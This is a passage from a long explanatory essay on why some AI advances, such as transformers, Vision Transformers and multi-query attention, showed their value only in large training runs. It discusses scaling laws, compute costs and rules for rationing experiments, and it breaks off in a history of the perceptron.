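# Major AI advances whose value appeared only after costly large-scale validation

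## How AI research ideas are tested, and what rationing compute means

AI today relies largely on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers improve them mostly by trial. They change a network's design, its data or the way it learns, then train one model with the change and one without it and compare the two. Compute, the processing power available to researchers, limits how many trials they can run and how large each can be. Researchers first try most ideas on models far smaller than the ones companies deploy, so they have to guess from a small model's behaviour how an idea will do in a large one.

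Some of the advances behind current AI systems looked weak or ordinary at the sizes most researchers could afford, and proved valuable only when someone paid for a large run. Four cases help show whether a researcher short of compute, choosing projects sensibly, would have given up on the ideas that later mattered most: neural networks in the decades before compute became abundant; GPT-3, the language model OpenAI presented in 2020; mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to only a few of their sub-networks; and reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains a language model by rewarding worked solutions whose final answers a program can check. Judging these cases requires a few terms and a rough idea of what experiments cost.

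### What a training run is

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, which are random at the start of training, so the first predictions are useless. The computer feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted each token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The measure of error is called the loss.

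Researchers usually report a model's loss on text kept out of training, because a model can do well on passages it has memorised. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an OpenAI panel about that model, gives another reason to trust this measure. Ordinary exams mean much less for a model that can train on the entire internet, so the field instead looks at how well the model compresses good text it has not seen. Compression and prediction are equivalent here, since a better predictor needs fewer bits to encode the text.

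Hyperparameters are settings that the model does not learn and that researchers choose before training begins. The best known is the learning rate, which controls how far each parameter moves at each step. A poor choice can make a good method look bad, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are more sensitive to poor choices.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it takes. Training passes every token through the network, so the total grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A common approximation is six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model of one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Dividing that total by the FLOP a chip delivers in an hour and multiplying by the chip's hourly price gives the cost.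 Denain and Wu (2026) use this method in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800 chip. They assume that most training reaches 15% to 35% of the peak and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% of the peak and $2 an hour, the example run takes about 135 chip-hours and costs about $270. A model with a hundred times the parameters, trained on a hundred times the text, costs ten thousand times as much, about $2.7 million.

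Why should the text grow along with the model? The answer comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that give a model's loss as a function of its size, its data or its training compute. The most widely used one, in the form that Lourie and colleagues give, is (with simpler letters)

L = e + a/p^m + b/d^n

where p is the number of parameters and d the number of tokens. The term e is the loss that no amount of scale removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, and researchers estimate a, b, m and n by training models of several sizes. Suppose now that compute is fixed, so that p times d equals some budget c. Too small a model leaves the second term large, and too little text leaves the third term large. Minimising the sum gives a best model size proportional to c^(n/(m+n)), and a loss that falls towards e as c^(−mn/(m+n)). When the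 two exponents m and n are equal, the best size grows as the square root of compute, and so does the best amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that parameters and data should indeed grow at the same rate. It follows that compute grows as the square of model size, and nearly everything about the cost of testing ideas follows from that.

Researchers often convert improvements in loss into compute, because it is hard to judge how much an improvement of 0.05 in loss matters. The compute-equivalent gain of an idea is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. A gain of 2x means the new method matches the old one with half the compute, and 0.9x means it does worse. Earlier work had mostly treated the gain as one number, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function f(C), where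 the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. When Gundlach and colleagues measured standard improvements one at a time on a small model, most gains were below 2x. The gains also overlap, so a bundle of improvements whose individual gains multiply to 21.7x yielded only 7.9x together.

If f(C) is the same at every C, a researcher can measure it once, on the cheapest model available. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Gradient Updates, illustrates this with two parallel lines on a graph of capability against compute, one shifted sideways from the other. If the lines have different slopes, the distance between them changes with the size of the run. The idea is then scale-dependent, and its gain on a small model may differ from its gain on a large one. It may even help at one size and hurt at the other.

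### From a small-scale test to a large-scale validation

Researchers usually begin with a small-scale test, on a model far smaller than the one the idea is meant for. Lourie and colleagues, for instance, worked with models from 4 million to 268 million parameters, and their smallest trained in under an hour on a single chip. If the result looks promising, researchers do a mid-sized run to see whether the gain holds up as the model grows. The last stage is large-scale validation, a run near the size of intended use. Laboratories often use the term "derisking runs" for the experimental runs that prepare for the final run, which produces the model they release. Not every idea goes through all of these stages, and a laboratory may bundle many changes into a single large run, which saves compute but makes it harder to tell what effect each change had.

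Because compute grows with the square of model size, the early stages use far less of it than the late ones. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. They took advantage of this to compare two arrangements of the layers inside a transformer, the network design behind current language models, using 1,535 runs. The 639 runs at 4 million parameters used about a hundredth of the compute of one run at 1 billion, the 640 at 34 million used about six tenths, and the 256 at 134 million used as much as four such runs. The whole study therefore used less compute than five runs at 1 billion parameters.

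*Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, proposes testing each candidate change at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full scale, shrinking the model and its data together. Because both shrink, the compute for each run is proportional to the square of its scale, so the five runs together use 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 55% of the compute of one full run. The half-size run alone uses nearly half of that, and a series that stopped at 30% would use only 14% of a full run. The 45% saving from all five runs is useful but modest, given that, as Chen and colleagues note, a company may have hundreds of candidate changes waiting. They also recommend smaller runs because the chips set aside for experiments may not have enough memory to hold the full model.

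In their own example, they added each film's genre to the text from which a language model recommends films. The change lowered the rate at which the right film appeared among the model's top ten suggestions when they used a small share of the training data, but raised it when they used all of the data. Anyone who had stopped after the small test would have wrongly concluded that the idea was worthless, which is a false negative. The model stayed the same size, and one film dataset is a thin basis for generalising, but the example shows that such a reversal can happen in ordinary engineering work.

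The opposite mistake may well be more common. The same Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, describing many software ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Large runs would therefore be needed to weed out such ideas even if every good idea looked good at small scale.

These compute figures assume one run per size. A fair comparison requires several, because both the old method and the new one need reasonably good hyperparameters. A researcher who tries 64 settings, each at 1% of the compute of a full run, has used 64% of a full run's compute before learning anything about larger sizes. The runs with the old method can be reused as the baseline for every later idea, so their compute is shared across many comparisons.

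### Where laboratories spend their compute

Spending figures suggest that even the companies with the most compute have to ration it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu estimated that 9.6% of that, around $500 million, went to final training runs of released models. They repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, using spending disclosed in their stock-market filings. Final runs took 22.6% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research and development compute over the year studied, and 12.3% of the $216 million that Z.ai spent.

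The remaining 77% to 90% covers experiments at various scales, but also the generation of synthetic training data, basic research, and models that the companies trained and never released, so not all of it is the cost of testing ideas. Outsiders cannot split it further. The figures are also shares of dollars, not of computation. Denain and Wu point out that experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. The OpenAI figure rests on documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included a forecast for the last quarter, and on Epoch AI's guess that a reported research expense covered two years. The share that MiniMax spent on final runs falls to about 12% if its video models, whose training compute is hard to estimate, are left out. Still, final runs took well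 under half of the spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size, and errors of this kind would not change that.

More recent figures are less detailed. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments, although its final training run was smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and about half to serve users. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least 66% of that went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic's IPO filing does not separate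 training from research, so the share spent on final runs remains unknown.

By comparison, a large-scale validation the size of GPT-4.5's training run would probably cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. That range uses Epoch AI's assumptions of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research and development compute beyond its final training runs, enough to repeat those final runs only nine times. Even the richest laboratory of the day could therefore run full-scale tests of very few of the hundreds of ideas in circulation.

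Individual teams also have limited compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. This suggests that compute is scarce, since people don't usually measure value in something they have plenty of, but a survey answer of this kind is a loose measure.

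University groups have far less compute, and research on whether ideas depend on scale comes largely from people who, like them, cannot test at scale. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, trained models of up to 29 million parameters, and their largest scaling experiments took about 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, at least ten million times more. The group's first author told the writer of the Epoch AI essay that they were short of compute, and they had to project their results across five orders of magnitude to reach the sizes they wanted to discuss.

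### Three ways to ration compute

All AI researchers limit their use of compute to some degree. A compute-rationing researcher does so strictly, choosing ideas by expected gain per unit of compute and stopping work on those that fail a low-compute test. This policy is reasonable because most ideas fail, and a researcher who gave each one a large run would run out of compute after a handful. At least three different rules fit this description, depending on what counts as a low-compute test.

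Under the cut-off rule, the researcher tests an idea at the one scale the budget allows and drops it if it shows no gain. Under the trend rule, the researcher tests the idea at several small sizes, extrapolates the results to full scale, and funds it if the projected gain is large enough. Under the reserve rule, the researcher sets aside a fixed share of compute for ideas that cannot be judged from small tests and rations the rest as usual.

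Suppose an idea has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.9x in a run with 1% of the full run's compute, 1.1x at 10%, and 3x at full scale. Because compute grows with the square of model size, the two smaller runs train models a tenth and about a third of the full size. At full scale, the old method would need three times the compute to match the idea, so the idea is well worth having.

Under the cut-off rule, a researcher with only enough compute for the 1% run sees 0.9x and drops the idea, while one with enough for the 10% run sees 1.1x and keeps it. The compute budget alone decides whether the same idea is kept. Even the 1.1x gain is small enough that an unlucky choice of hyperparameters could easily erase it.

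The trend rule uses both runs, which take 11% of the compute of a full run, plus the matching runs with the old method. The gain rose by a factor of 1.22 (1.1 divided by 0.9) while compute rose tenfold. If the losses of both methods follow power laws in compute, with the irreducible part already subtracted, the gain is also a power law, and another tenfold rise in compute should multiply it by 1.22 again, to 1.34x at full scale. A researcher who accepts any projection above 1.2x would go ahead with the full run, but one who requires 1.5x would not. The projection correctly shows the gain growing but is far too low, because the invented idea improves faster between 10% and full scale than the power law through the first two points.

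Measurement error makes this worse. If each of the two small results could be off by 10% in either direction, the projection ranges from 0.99x, which is no gain, to 1.81x, which is still below the true 3x.

Chen and colleagues made a working procedure from something close to the trend rule. They fit a power law to the losses from the small runs, then use the scatter to compute the probability that the changed model will beat the old one at full scale by more than some margin. If that probability exceeds 90%, they suggest treating the change as effective and worth a more faithful test. Their formula has three unknowns, so estimating the scatter takes at least four runs, and the uncertainty widens as the target moves away from the data. They report that the method separated good changes from neutral and harmful ones across more than 40 trials on three families of recommendation models. These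 results support the rule, but in the design they describe, the largest small run is half the full size, so the projection covers only a fourfold rise in compute. The invented idea needs a projection over a tenfold rise, and a university group projecting from runs of 10^18 FLOP to a model like GPT-4o would have to cover a rise of at least ten millionfold.

Under the reserve rule, nobody relies on the projection. If the invented idea gets a place, it can go straight to a full run, where its 3x benefit is clear. A laboratory that can pay for ten full runs a year and reserves a fifth of its compute can validate two ideas. If eight are waiting and the staff cannot rank them, the invented idea has a one in four chance of being tested this year. Someone must also decide which ideas small tests "cannot judge". Failing a small test should not be enough, or every failed idea would qualify. Reasonable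 grounds would include a change of sign between 1% and 10%, or an argument from the mechanism for why the benefit should arrive late.

The cut-off rule rejects this idea at the smaller budget. The trend rule keeps it if the threshold is modest, and the reserve rule keeps it if the reserve has room. Whether the reserve justifies the compute it uses depends on how often ideas like this one occur and how valuable they are.

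### The test for each case

History did not label its ideas 0.9x and 3x, so each of the four cases needs reconstructing, under the same four headings.

One is what people knew at the time: which results existed, at which sizes, and what informed researchers expected. A later run's success does not count as evidence people had before it.

Another thing to identify for each advance is the cheapest experiment that would have shown a signal, meaning either a gain clearly larger than the noise between runs or a gain that grew steadily with model size. Sometimes a researcher had already run that experiment, but few people took notice. Other ideas may show no signal below a certain model size. The Epoch AI essay suggests that training on human ratings of a model's answers, and training for reasoning, would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model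 of 2019. If so, even careful experiments on small models would not have shown that these methods work.

The cost of validation is also measured against the budgets of its time, because compute gets cheaper and budgets grow. By Epoch AI's estimate, a laboratory with chips equivalent to a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and OpenAI passed that mark in 2025. A run that once strained a whole company can become a routine experiment a few years later, so an idea dropped for lack of compute may only have been early.

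The conclusion each rule would have led to depends on whose budget is meant. A university group and a large company following the same cut-off rule can reach opposite conclusions about one idea, as the invented example showed.

These cases are famous because they worked, so drawing lessons from them also requires looking at ideas that failed after expensive tests and ideas that proved their value in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that most measured progress in algorithms came from ideas whose gains grow with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that the field developed such ideas because its compute was growing. If compute budgets had stayed flat, researchers might have looked for ideas that work well in small models, and found them. On that view, the mistake of researchers who rationed compute, if any, lay less in their choice of test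 than in their forecast of how much compute would soon be available. Someone who expected flat budgets had good reason to pass over an idea that needed a thousand times more compute.

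## Ways an idea's value can depend on scale

Anyone who drops an idea after a small test is assuming that its compute-equivalent gain would not have improved much in a larger run. Whether that assumption is safe depends on the shape of f(C), the gain as a function of training compute. The gain may be constant, or it may rise with compute. The new method may do worse than the old one in small runs and better in large ones. It may learn nothing until the model passes some threshold. Or the idea may save a resource that the test does not measure, in which case f(C) stays near 1 however useful the idea is.

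### Constant and rising gains

Suppose that, with the irreducible part subtracted, the old method's loss falls as A/C^x and the new method's as B/C^y. Setting the old method's loss at compute C equal to the new method's loss at C/f gives

f(C) = k · C^(1 − x/y), where k = (A/B)^(1/y).

If the two exponents are equal, C is raised to the power zero and the gain is k at every size. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with size for as long as both power laws hold.

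The choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns the measured error into changes to the parameters, seems to give a constant gain. Gundlach and colleagues compared AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, with the older stochastic gradient descent, which needed 1.67 times as much compute on a small model. Across several model sizes, the losses fell at nearly the same rate with both, though stochastic gradient descent was less stable. All three rules keep an idea like this if the gain is large enough to stand out from the noise, and the cut-off rule does so with the least compute.

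Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that nobody knows beforehand whether a gain will stay constant as models grow, and that finding out takes tests at several sizes. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested two refinements of the transformer that they expected to help equally at any size: layer normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep training stable, and rotary embeddings, which encode how far apart two tokens are. Between a model of about 50 million parameters and one of about 110 million, the gain from layer normalization fell from 1.84x to 1.42x, and the gain from rotary embeddings fell from 1.87x to 1.35x. They stopped every run after 50,000 steps, but the larger model needs about 600,000 to finish learning, so some of the fall may come from stopping early. Two sizes are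 also too few to distinguish a constant gain from one that slowly shrinks.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from switching from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to transformers grew with scale. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. A transformer uses an operation called attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones at once. The researchers trained a modern transformer, an older-style transformer without four later refinements, and an LSTM built largely to the best practice of 2017. The transformers ranged from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all trained on the same web text. The researchers subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from the best loss reached at each amount of compute and fitted a power law to the results.

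The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. With 0.067 and 0.093 in the formula above, the gain grows as C^0.28, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies it by about 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the modern transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The estimated gain was about 77x at the compute levels of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. Extending the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gave 352x for an early transformer. That figure excludes a later correction to how laboratories divided compute between model size and text.

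The figures of 77x and 352x are less reliable than 7.9x and 29x, because the largest runs used only about 10^18 FLOP. The scatter around the fitted lines is small, with an error of at most 0.001 on each exponent. But when Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter, holding the losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, their estimate of the total gain from all improvements by 2023 ranged from 485x to 35,860x, compared with 3,360x in the main analysis.

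An error of that size in the exponents is quite possible, because the LSTM may not have had its best settings. The researchers tried eight learning rates at each size and took most other LSTM settings from a 2017 study. At least one of that study's recommendations, dropout, was wrong for their purpose. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a small LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without it and a worse loss of 6.5 with it. The researchers found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings may exist that would narrow the gap or change its slope. Sanderson and colleagues give some outside support for a large gain at 2017 levels of compute. They calculated a gain of 20x to 50x in runs of around 10^19 FLOP, using translation results that the transformer's inventors published that year.

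On these figures, a researcher short of compute would not have dropped the transformer. It was already far ahead at a loss of 5.3, which it reached with about 10^15 FLOP, or a few seconds of work for the H800 chip in the earlier cost example. The cut-off rule would have kept the idea but greatly underestimated it. An idea with a smaller head start would have fared worse. If its gain began at 1.05x and grew at the same rate, it would reach almost 14x after four more tenfold increases in compute, but in a single small test the gain would be indistinguishable from noise. The researcher could detect it only by measuring carefully at several sizes and looking for a trend.

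### Crossing curves

The formula for a rising gain also produces crossing curves when k is small enough, because f(C) then starts below 1. The fitted lines for the LSTM and the modern transformer meet near 10^13 FLOP if extended to lower compute, and below that point the LSTM would be better. Extrapolating that far below the data is unreliable, but it suggests that a rising gain and a crossing may be the same phenomenon observed at different compute budgets.

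Researchers have observed such a crossing in image recognition. Until 2020 the field relied on convolutional networks, whose design assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts each picture into square patches and processes them with a standard transformer as if they were words. It has to learn almost everything about the layout of pictures from examples.

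"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared Vision Transformers with convolutional networks by training both on random subsets of Google's collection of 303 million images and testing how well each recognised objects in ImageNet, a standard test set. One Vision Transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar computational cost after training on 9 million images, but better after training on 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal. The convolutional networks also did better when trained on ImageNet's own 1.3 million images. With all 303 million images, the largest Vision Transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. A large convolutional network trained on the same labelled images reached 87.54% and took about four times the chip time. Another, trained on ImageNet and on the same images without their labels, reached 88.4% but took about five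 times the chip time.

The cut-off rule, applied to ImageNet alone, would have rejected the Vision Transformer. The trend rule would have kept it, since the gap closed and then reversed as the number of images grew. The result depended more on data than on compute. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on the full collection and varied only the compute, Vision Transformers needed two to four times less compute than convolutional networks to reach the same performance, and they led with small amounts of compute as well as large ones. A researcher with few chips and a huge image collection would probably have seen the advantage, while one with many chips and only ImageNet would probably have missed it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues estimate that anyone could train a large Vision Transformer on the public collection of 14 million images in about 30 days with eight cores of a rented Google chip.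 Theirs reached 85.30% accuracy on ImageNet.

Later work also moved the crossing point. Other researchers closed much of the gap on small image sets by altering the training images more heavily and doing more to keep the network from memorising them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had already found that limiting memorisation was essential on ImageNet, but in the subset experiment they deliberately used the same settings at every size to compare the networks themselves. So part of what looked in 2020 like a property of transformers was due to how people trained them.

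### Thresholds

Some methods may teach a model nothing until it is already fairly capable. The clearest candidate is learning from reward, where a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has about a 47% chance of at least one success in a batch of 64 attempts. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 tries, the chance is below 0.1%, and nearly all the compute used for the attempts produces no learning.

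Below such a threshold, f(C) has no useful value, not even one below 1x, because no amount of compute spent on the new method at that model size would match the old one. Gundlach and colleagues allow for a similar case in their formal definition, which leaves the function undefined if one method levels off before reaching the other's performance.

The cut-off rule drops an idea of this kind. The trend rule drops it too if every affordable test falls below the threshold, because extrapolating from repeated failures predicts another failure. That leaves the reserve rule, unless the researcher can measure something that changes before learning begins, such as the success rate. If that rate climbs from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 between two model sizes, the researcher could estimate the size at which reward would start to work. This estimate requires a theory of why the method fails, which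 comparing losses does not. Forethought thinks reward-based training probably depends strongly on scale but finds no conclusive evidence.

### Benefits that the test does not measure

The last pattern concerns ideas that do not change the training loss but save some other resource. An example is multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) and which reduces the data a transformer must load from memory as it writes. For each token, attention computes a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens and combines their values according to how well they match. Several units called heads do this in parallel, each normally with its own keys and values. When generating text, the model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory and loads them again for each new token. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues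 (2023), in *GQA*, call this loading, together with loading the model's parameters, a severe bottleneck.

Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set of keys and values, which divides the amount of key and value data to store and load by the number of heads. According to Sanderson and colleagues, English-to-German translation quality was practically unchanged in the 2019 tests, at 28.5 on a standard score against 28.4 for ordinary attention. Predictions became slightly less accurate, and training took about as long per token as before. But the time to produce each output token fell twelvefold, from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

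A researcher who looked only at training loss would have seen no reason to adopt multi-query attention. Sanderson and colleagues measured its compute-equivalent gain in training as 0.67x at 50 million parameters and 0.93x at 110 million, and the benefit does not show up in training at any size. None of the three rules helps here. The reserve rule would be the most wasteful, since it would use a full training run and still compare training losses. Timing the model as it generates text would reveal the benefit with little compute. Even that is hardly necessary, because the memory saving can be calculated from the number of heads.

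Ainslie and colleagues later made the idea easier to adopt in large models. They converted trained models to multi-query attention using 5% of the original training compute. They also developed a compromise in which small groups of heads share keys and values, which kept quality close to that of ordinary attention and ran nearly as fast as multi-query attention.

Measuring gains in FLOP also misses ideas that save time without saving arithmetic. FlashAttention reorganises the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data between its slow and fast memory. The number of operations stays the same, so its gain in FLOP is about 1x, but it shortened Sanderson and colleagues' training runs from 106 minutes to 83 on the smaller model and from 484 minutes to 320 on the larger.

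### When poor tuning hides a good idea

Small tests can also mislead because the researcher chose the wrong hyperparameters, whatever the true shape of f(C). Lourie and colleagues measured how many settings a researcher has to try at small sizes to find a reliable scaling law. They trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters with randomly drawn settings, kept the best, fitted a scaling law, and checked it on models of up to 268 million parameters. With 4 settings per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but predicted the performance of larger models poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

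Good settings are rare for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings therefore has about a 72% chance of missing that range at the smaller size and about a 27% chance at the larger. This means the models that take the least compute to train are also the easiest to misjudge. The problem is worse when a new method is compared with an old one, because the old method often has settings that many people have refined over years, while the new one has only those its inventor had time to try. That difference in tuning can easily hide a real gain of 1.3x.

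Tuning very small models thoroughly takes little compute, since 256 runs at 4 million parameters and 256 at 34 million together use only about a quarter of the compute of a single run at 1 billion. Using an entire compute budget on a few runs at the largest size it allows is probably a poor choice.

Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs, one with normalization layers before the main operations in each block and one with them after. The field had taken nearly three years to settle which was better. The original transformer put the layers after. Researchers moved them before in 2018, an influential 2019 study still favoured the old position for translation with plentiful data, and a theoretical analysis in 2020 decided the question in favour of the new one. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with runs at only three sizes. Putting the layers first gave a better loss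 trend over those sizes and was easier to tune at each one, even though they had tried about four times as many settings for the older arrangement at the two smaller sizes.

The researchers knew the right answer before they began, which makes this a weaker test than predicting an unsettled result. The analysis also required judgement. When they let each arrangement have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves crossed beyond the tested sizes, and the older arrangement did better from there on. When they required both to share one irreducible loss, the newer arrangement remained better. They chose the newer arrangement because the evidence was strongest near the tested sizes and because a design that is hard to tune is worse in practice.

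Extrapolation is unreliable for the same reason. Lourie and colleagues drew several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes and fitted a scaling law to each sample. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because each sample gave a different irreducible loss, which small models are too far from reaching to estimate precisely. Their small-scale laws did hold across about one order of magnitude. The 352x figure for transformers depends on a much longer extrapolation. However, Gundlach and colleagues gave both networks the same irreducible loss, reasoning that it depends on the text and not the model, and found that varying it between 1.6 and 2.2 made little difference to their total.

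Comparing losses in small runs can be used to judge changes to the model but not changes to the training data, because a lower loss reliably means a more capable model only while the data stays the same.

### The dispute over where large advances come from

These patterns bear on an argument that began in May 2025, when Henry Josephson, a co-author of *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, summarised its findings for Epoch AI's newsletter. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that the largest advances "couldn't just be scaled up from smaller versions" and needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Josephson estimated that such ideas, above all the transformer, accounted for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Ideas that help at every size, such as layer normalization, were useful but minor. He and his co-authors obtained a 3.5x gain by combining three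 of them in a small model.

One reply to Josephson is that the three main examples supporting his view, the transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention, all first appeared in runs of about 10^19 FLOP or less, around a ten-millionth of the compute of a frontier training run at the time of the exchange. On this view, the important question is whether small experiments can predict a large gain, even if the gain they show is smaller. If returns improve with scale in a regular way, a careful researcher can project them.

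The transformer does not fit a definition under which an idea gives little benefit, or does harm, until compute is plentiful. The base model published in 2017 took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, and the larger version took 2.3 × 10^19. Competing systems of similar quality took 7.7 × 10^19 and 1.2 × 10^21 respectively, from which Sanderson and colleagues calculated a gain of 20x to 50x. The transformer therefore already had a twentyfold advantage in a run that would cost about $7 on the assumptions of the earlier example. Sanderson and colleagues cite one study in which LSTMs were more efficient at small sizes, but that study concerned speech, and Gundlach and colleagues found transformers well ahead on text even in tiny runs.

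Multi-query attention does not support Josephson's claim much better. He wrote that its benefits were not apparent in 2019 because researchers had tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern. But the 2019 tests already showed the twelvefold speed-up. Fewer people probably cared about the cost of generating text at the time.

The experiments covered only two model sizes, so they are also weak evidence that the methods' value depends on compute, though the trend may be real. Besides multi-query attention, Sanderson and colleagues tested sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Its gain rose from 0.52x at 50 million parameters to 0.96x at 110 million. They took the fact that both methods moved towards 1x as a sign that the gains depend on compute, but neither method exceeded 1x, and the figures are inconsistent. At the larger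 size both methods finished with a lower loss than the ordinary model. By the paper's own formula, a method that reaches the ordinary model's final loss within the same number of steps has a gain of at least 1x.

Tom Davidson, whose 2023 paper with colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain, had objected that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress had not slowed although fewer groups could make runs at the frontier. Josephson replied that the meaning of "small" had changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips is small for a leading laboratory but out of reach for most other researchers. This is a fair point, since a hundred chips running for a week, at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for an H800, deliver about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 600 times the compute of the larger 2017 transformer. Laboratories may well be finding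 today's improvements at that scale, but they publish too little for outsiders to know.

The three examples are also unrepresentative of the many modest improvements that make up the rest of a laboratory's work. Large single advances are easier to notice than small ones, so researchers probably find them earlier and with less compute.

### Discovery, validation and use

Separating the compute needed to discover an idea, validate it and benefit from it resolves much of the disagreement. Sanderson and colleagues move toward this distinction in the revised version of their paper. They explain that dependence on compute refers to the scale at which an idea's largest benefits appear and researchers confirm them, and that the idea itself may come from small experiments.

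Discovery includes the first run that shows the idea works and the failed attempts before it. For the transformer, the published runs would cost between about $7 and $50 in chip time today. Failed variants must have added to that, but nobody has published a full account of them. Discovery also takes skill, which compute can partly replace. Forethought gives the example of a badly built transformer trained at 2026 scale, which might beat an LSTM by only 100x instead of 1,000x but would still be an obvious success. In a small run, an equally clumsy attempt at an idea worth 1.05x would look like a failure. Even skilled researchers may need a large run to discover an idea whose value appears only above a certain scale.

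The compute needed for validation depends on how far the intended size is from the sizes already tested, and on how much the researcher trusts the trend. Validation can take little compute when a large trained model already exists. For example, Ainslie and colleagues' conversion method lets a laboratory check multi-query attention on a large model using a twentieth of its original training compute. A new network design usually has no such shortcut, so a laboratory has to train it at scale to be sure.

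The compute needed to benefit from an idea depends on the scale at which its gain is large. A university group training a language model with 10^16 FLOP gets a gain of roughly 8 times from the transformer, while a company with 10^22 FLOP may get several hundred times. Both can know about the idea, and the university group may even have invented it, but the company gets most of the benefit. By contrast, the saving from multi-query attention comes with every token the model generates, so most of it goes to whoever serves the most users.

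A researcher who rations compute does the most harm when discovering an idea takes a lot of compute, and much less when only benefiting from it does. The evidence for Josephson's position is mostly about the compute needed to benefit from ideas, while the evidence against it is about discovery. The two sides disagree most substantively about validation, and neither has good data on it. It would help to know how many ideas improved steadily across several small sizes and then levelled off or reversed in a large run, but laboratories seldom publish those results.

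## Neural networks before abundant compute

Most researchers gave up on neural networks around 1970 and again in the 1990s, the second time with experimental results that supported the decision.

### From the perceptron to the digit reader

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt (1958) introduced the perceptron as a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control", but the device only multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, added the results, and answered yes if the total exceeded a threshold. After a wrong answer, the training procedure adjusted the weights slightly. Yann LeCun's *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) describes the weights in Rosenblatt's machine as motorised potentiometers, which are dials turned by small motors. The US Navy paid for Rosenblatt's laboratory, according to Communications of the ACM, while the Air Force and the Office of Naval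 Research supported the early work of Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's best-known critic.

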